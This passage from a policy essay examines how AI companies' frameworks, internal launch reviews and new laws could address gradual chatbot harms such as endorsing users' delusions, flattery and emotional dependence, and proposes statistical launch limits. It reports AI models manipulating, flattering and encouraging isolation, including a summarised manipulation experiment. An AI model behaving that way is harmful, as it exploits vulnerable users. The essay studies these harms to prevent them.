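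Such a diagram can show where a company has no protection, even if nobody knows exactly how many people would be harmed. It doesn't provide the probability that a rule for blocking launches would ideally use. For delusions, a company could base the rule on how often the model endorses them in test conversations. Emotional dependence may take months to develop, and a test that long before release would delay the model by months. A developer therefore has a better excuse for leaving dependence out of the launch decision than for leaving out delusions, provided someone looks for it after release.

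Developers can also point out that they can correct gradual harms as they appear. That is a good reason to put biological safeguards in place first, but a weaker reason to give staff no power over gradual harms, since someone needs the authority to correct them.

The last argument for keeping the frameworks' list of risks short rests on existing law. A court can make a company pay for harming its users, which gives the company a reason to be careful, but a lawsuit after a pandemic would be too late to help. Perhaps a company's own rules should therefore concentrate on the disasters that the law can't handle. Lawmakers have already started to cover psychological harm. Fearnley and colleagues cite Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, which defines harm as "physical or psychological" and makes online services manage the risk of harmful content.

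But the protection is uneven, particularly for adults. Sonia Livingstone, a professor of social psychology at the London School of Economics, told Transformer that adults are as vulnerable as children to a chatbot's flattery, yet most of the new proposals are for children. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2024, worries about a patchwork of laws that each target a different risk. A Californian bill to protect children, AB 1064, would originally have required developers to put their products through a safety audit. Legislators weakened it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, arguing that it could unintentionally stop minors from using chatbots at all.

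## Ways to cover the remaining harms

Whether or not frameworks took anything away from the psychologist, she still has no rule that could hold back next week's release. OpenAI could give her one by adding the kind of harm she works on to its framework, or by creating a separate review for harm from ordinary use. If it does neither, legislators and courts may put pressure on it. Here is what each remedy could give her if it worked as intended.

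| Part of standing | A wider framework | A separate review | Outside law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | A research leader, as in biology | A named executive | Lawyers, for the duties the law lists |
| Measurement | A test of each frontier model | A test of each version and each change of tone | Usually none before release |
| Launch-blocking rule | Safeguards required above a threshold | No release above a limit | Only where the law bans a feature |
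| Route upwards | The Safety Advisory Group | The executive, then the board | The company's lawyers |
| Record | A summary on request | Scores and written reasons | Documents that a court can demand |
| Protection from retaliation | Company policy, with a clearer breach to report | Company policy | Whistleblower law, if she reports a violation |

### A wider framework

Google DeepMind has gone further in this direction than OpenAI by setting an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. It acknowledges that manipulation does its harm relatively slowly and that society has some defences against it. OpenAI's criteria treat slowness as a reason to leave a risk out, whereas Google DeepMind includes manipulation and treats its slowness as a reason not to demand very costly security against theft of the model. The psychologist could cite this as a precedent for giving a slow harm a threshold,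 provided the safeguards suit it.

The company has also found a way to measure manipulation. In an experiment that Google DeepMind (2026) described in March, researchers recorded people's attitudes and then randomly assigned them to three groups. One group had no AI, one interacted with a model that steered them explicitly, and one interacted with a model that steered them less explicitly. The researchers then checked how attitudes and behaviour had changed. They measured how well manipulation worked and also the model's propensity to manipulate, which most framework tests leave out.

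Emotional dependence would still not meet Google DeepMind's definition, because it can develop without anyone misusing the model.

The EU's Code of Practice covers a wider range of risks. Companies that sign it must always assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, and keep reducing each risk until it is acceptable. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that they must write scenarios showing how each risk could come about.

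The code's manipulation category covers the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, so accidental flattery fits it badly. Emotional dependence is more likely to be covered by the open-ended duty, since one could fairly call it a public health risk if a popular chatbot made many people ill or isolated. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk also takes a model's reach into account, which helps cover harms that affect only a small share of users. But the definition also requires the risk to be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and a company could argue that much weaker chatbots flatter people too.

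Another difficulty is that the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to models, not the systems that companies build with them. Under the code, signatories should consider the software around a model, but much of what makes a chatbot absorbing, such as its memory and system prompt, belongs to the system. The company also writes its own list of further risks, so the psychologist would have to persuade whoever is responsible for that list.

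Some developers, including NVIDIA and Cohere, choose risks that fit their business. Cohere, which sells mainly to other companies, recognises that ordinary use can cause harm, such as a discriminatory decision or insecure code. Such harms are the closest to the psychologist's problem, because they can happen without anyone attacking or misusing the model. A company whose customers use its models for office work has little reason to add emotional dependence to its list. But if every developer chose risks based on how people use its products, a company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users would probably put dependence near the top.

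The main objection to a longer list is that reviewers would pay less attention to each risk. That objection is much weaker if the new risks have their own reviewers and the main group sees only the results that exceed a limit. A longer list would still miss changes in tone that don't trigger the framework's tests.

### A review for harm in ordinary use

OpenAI already has parts of a separate process. It promised in May 2025 to treat behaviour problems as launch-blocking, and it tests for emotional reliance before release. What it lacks is a published limit and a named person who has to apply it. A complete process for emotional reliance could look like this:

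1. **Owner.** A senior clinician or psychologist runs the test. She reports to someone outside the product team, so her pay does not depend on how often people use the chatbot.
2. **Test.** Simulated users talk to the whole product, with its memory and system prompt switched on, over ten sessions of 30 turns each. The company repeats the test whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the memory.
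3. **Limit.** The company decides in advance how often the chatbot may encourage dependence, and how many conversations it needs to be sure.
4. **Decision-maker.** An executive with no responsibility for growth has to sign. Without the signature, the release does not go ahead.
5. **Appeal.** The product team can appeal against a refusal and the testers against an approval. A board committee answers in writing within a week, and the release waits.
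6. **Monitoring.** After release, the owner surveys a random sample of users who agree to take part, reads complaints, and can reopen the review.

The Model Spec can help the testers decide what to count. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) said the model should support people's ties to others and avoid encouraging isolation or reliance on itself. The version of October 2026 added a default on human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A grader could check whether the chatbot claimed to miss the user, discouraged him from seeing a friend, or kept him talking after he hinted he wanted to stop.

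But respect for human agency can also be a reason to let a dependent user keep talking to a chatbot. Mowshowitz discusses how the Spec treats a user who tells the model not to let him order sweets on impulse. If he later asks for a cake, the model reminds him of his rule, but it orders the cake if he explicitly cancels the rule. By the same logic, a man who had asked his chatbot to end every conversation at midnight could cancel that rule at 12:05 and keep talking. Mowshowitz thinks users should be able to make such rules harder to cancel. This seems right for someone who is losing sleep over a chatbot, at least if he chose the restriction himself.

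The Spec can't supply the limit, because someone still has to say how far short of it a model may fall.

Rules for teenagers are another source of test questions. Infobae notes that the August 2026 version of the Spec clarified how models should interact with them. OpenAI launched a teenage version of ChatGPT the same day. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) reports that this version is not allowed to suggest that it has feelings for the user. Testers can check that rule by counting how often the chatbot breaks it. The teenage version shows that OpenAI can make a less intimate chatbot. Elgan takes it as an admission that OpenAI knows the adult version is harmful, but that goes too far, since societies keep many things from children that adults may choose for themselves.

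A product that passes its company's own tests may not satisfy others. In October 2026, the campaign group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). OpenAI had run its own tests for users under 18. When two tests disagree this much, either may be wrong, so the appeal committee should be able to look at both.

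### Setting a limit when the cause is uncertain

A high rate of loneliness among heavy chatbot users is weak evidence that chatbots cause loneliness, because lonely people may turn to chatbots. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a randomised experiment, in which 625 active ChatGPT users were asked to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group (an effect of −0.10, p = 0.03), saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. Two weeks after they had gone back to using AI, the difference in loneliness remained and was slightly larger (−0.16, p = 0.02).

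The statistical evidence isn't overwhelming, and participants knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks. It is also unclear how much the psychologist can learn about flattery from the result. More than 84% of the participants said they used AI mostly for productivity, and some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI. If that is why they felt less lonely, a chatbot with a cooler tone might not have made a difference.

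The method may be more useful to her than the result. A trial that counts rare injuries needs hundreds of millions of users, but Zhao and colleagues needed only a few hundred because every participant can report how lonely they feel. A company could randomly assign people to two versions of a chatbot and ask them the same questions. The difference between two versions is presumably smaller than the difference between having AI and having none. If it were a quarter as large, the company would need about 16 times as many people, or 10,000, which is still easy for OpenAI. The trial would raise little ethical objection as long as the company didn't already suspect that one version was worse.

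Such a trial takes weeks, so the company also needs a limit it can apply to test conversations before a release. It can require the new version to be no worse than one it already considers acceptable, and it can set this limit without knowing how many people the behaviour injures. Medical researchers make a similar comparison when they test whether a cheaper drug is nearly as good as the standard one.

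Suppose the accepted version encourages dependence in 2% of test conversations, and the company will tolerate an increase of at most one percentage point. If the new version also scores 2%, testing each version in 1,000 conversations gives a margin of error of about 1.2 points, which is too wide to rule out an unacceptable increase. With 4,000 conversations each, the margin is about 0.6 points, and the new version passes. Roughly one harmless update in nine would fail at first by chance and need more testing. A version that really was a full point worse would pass only two or three times in 100.

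The limit of one point is a judgement, and someone could still argue for two. But the company would have that argument once, before any launch depended on it. Today, the psychologist has to prove that something is wrong. Under the rule, the product team would have to run more conversations if the evidence was inconclusive. OpenAI already treats uncertainty this way for biological weapons.

The company should keep comparing new versions with the same accepted version, or with a better one. If it always compared them with the previous release, five updates in a row could pass while each was half a point worse, and the last would be 2.5 points worse than the original version. GPT-5.1 Instant would have failed under either rule if OpenAI had tested enough conversations, since its failure rate on emotional reliance was about four points higher than its predecessor's.

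Catching dependence early matters because changing a product that users depend on can also harm them. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) describes a study of 54,861 Reddit posts about ChatGPT and the companion app Replika. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in Replika's forum after the app abruptly removed erotic role play in 2023, and from 20% to 33% in ChatGPT's forum after GPT-5 replaced the warmer GPT-4o. About 15% of the ChatGPT posts that expressed a sense of loss also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

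People who post in such forums are probably more attached than most, and their posts aren't clinical diagnoses. Julian De Freitas, who led the study, also can't tell how much of the reaction came from the apps' design and how much from users already having few friends. Still, the findings weaken the argument that a company can safely wait to correct gradual harms. A company that finds a problem after release should consider warning users, correcting it in stages and helping those who take the change badly.

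The process might add paperwork without giving reviewers any more power. A company could check for this by occasionally submitting a version it knows to be bad, such as the GPT-4o update of April 2025, without telling the reviewers, to see whether they stop it. It could also publish how many releases the review had delayed. If the number were still zero after three years, either the models would be unusually good or the limit would be too generous. Even if the process passed these checks, the chief executive could still overrule or abolish it.

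### What the law requires so far

Some of these harms can be covered by law, which a company's chief executive can't abolish. Governor Newsom signed another Californian bill, SB 243, in the same month that he vetoed AB 1064, and it came into force in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, which probably includes ChatGPT. Companies must publish a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide, and from July 2027 they must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. When a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind them at least every three hours of continuous use that it isn't human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

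SB 243 does little about dependence on chatbots. A boy who talks to one for two hours every evening might never see the law's reminders, and the reminders don't protect adults.

New York went further in a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *纽约州立法严限AI伴侣功能*, it bars chatbots from giving minors the impression that they are alive, have real feelings or have a personal relationship with the user. Companies must take reasonable steps to check users' ages and must treat every user as a minor until the company has confirmed otherwise. Adults who don't want to prove their age would therefore get the more restrained chatbot too. Technology companies object that the definitions are too broad and that teenagers shouldn't lose useful learning tools.

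PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) observes that states have acted partly because Congress hasn't. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. A later bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, responds to concern about what one of its sponsors calls "unhealthy emotional dependence" in Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee approved four measures on addictive design and chatbots.

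The House and Senate disagree about how much to require of online platforms. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harms such as compulsive use. In June 2026, the House passed a package that replaces this duty with a requirement to have reasonable policies and procedures. Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate* reports that Senator Rand Paul then blocked a quick vote on the Senate bill, arguing that platforms would remove lawful material to avoid liability.

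None of these federal bills appears to have become law by the end of November 2026, and any that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think voters want action on AI but say it is unclear what form that action will take.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, began an inquiry into companion chatbots and ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test for and monitor harm to children. The inquiry is a study and can't itself lead to a penalty, and the FTC does not appear to have published its findings. In 2026 the FTC confirmed a separate investigation of AI companies over risks to consumers. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic,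 OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the agency hasn't said whether it found any violation. Elbadil's *تحقيق فيدرالي يستهدف أنتروبك وأوبن إيه آي بسبب مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that the FTC sent more than 50 pages of questions, mostly about recent safety incidents, and asked for marketing that might have misled people.

The EU AI Act's ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities has applied since February 2025. It covers vulnerabilities that arise from age or disability, and it applies when a product's purpose or effect is to distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that drew a person with schizophrenia into a delusion might break the ban, though a court would have to decide whether agreeing with every user counts as exploiting the vulnerable ones.

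The EU's new Product Liability Directive may matter more. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and counts medically recognised damage to psychological health as an injury. European courts will therefore be able to award compensation for a psychotic episode.

American courts haven't yet decided whether an overly agreeable chatbot is a defective product. In May 2025, a federal judge let Megan Garcia's product-liability claims against Character Technologies go forward, but the company has since settled with several families, so those cases won't produce a verdict. Most of the suits against OpenAI are still pending.

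### How legal exposure helps staff

Suppose the psychologist's finding has a 5% chance of leading to a $1 billion judgment, and a delay to fix the model would cost $20 million. Releasing the model without the fix would cost the company an average of $50 million in damages, so it should pay for the delay even if its executives care only about money. She needs a lawyer to agree that the risk is real, but she doesn't have to persuade the executives that 3% is too many endorsed delusions.

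Her memo is also harder to ignore because an injured user's lawyers may later obtain it, as New Mexico obtained the messages of Meta's child safety staff. In California, a jury can award punitive damages against a company that consciously disregarded people's safety, and an unanswered warning would be good evidence that it did. But fear of a lawsuit might also lead a company to skip a test whose results could end up in court, or to tell staff to raise such concerns only by telephone. A law that requires the test removes the temptation to skip it, which is one reason to prefer such a law to liability alone.

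New laws can also protect employees' jobs, because each duty in SB 243 adds a violation they can report under California's whistleblower law. An employee who finds that the procedure for suicidal users doesn't work now has much more protection than she would have had in 2025, but the psychologist, whose concern is delusions in adults, has gained very little.

Critics of this remedy say that the law acts only after people have been hurt. That is largely true of lawsuits. A lawsuit over one model can affect the next, but someone has to be injured first, and companies release many generations of chatbots in the years a case takes. The criticism applies less to rules like New York's, which ban certain features from the start.

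### Rules that are too narrow

In *AI & Child Safety*, the policy writer Anton Leicht warns that legislators could waste this opportunity by passing rules only for children. He expects teenagers to lie about their age, switch accounts or move to chatbots with weaker safeguards. VPN downloads rose sharply when Britain began to enforce its Online Safety Act, and he cites evidence that minors were responsible for much of the increase. He also suspects that children's versions get less attention from their developers and from parents who are reassured by the label.

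His most interesting argument is that once a company has an approved age check, it can respond to any tragedy by saying that the system worked and the child or the parents got around it. OpenAI has already made a similar argument in court, saying that Adam Raine had broken its terms of service. Narrow rules could therefore weaken the legal pressure that gives staff like the psychologist some influence.

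Leicht overstates his case when he writes that age limits "really work nowhere", because a rule that some teenagers evade can still protect the others. Children also have a stronger claim to protection than adults, and legislators who disagree about other measures may agree on protecting children. But he is right that the underlying problem is how persuasive chatbots treat people who are easily influenced, many of whom are adults.

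He would prefer legislators to set broad safety goals and leave the details to private regulators, which the government would license and supervise. Private regulators could update their tests faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and might avoid shallow measures that companies learn to satisfy without becoming safer. But developers, who would pay the regulators, might choose the most lenient one, as banks once shopped around for favourable credit ratings. The government could reduce this risk by assigning regulators to companies and by withdrawing the licence of any regulator that approved a product that later caused serious harm.
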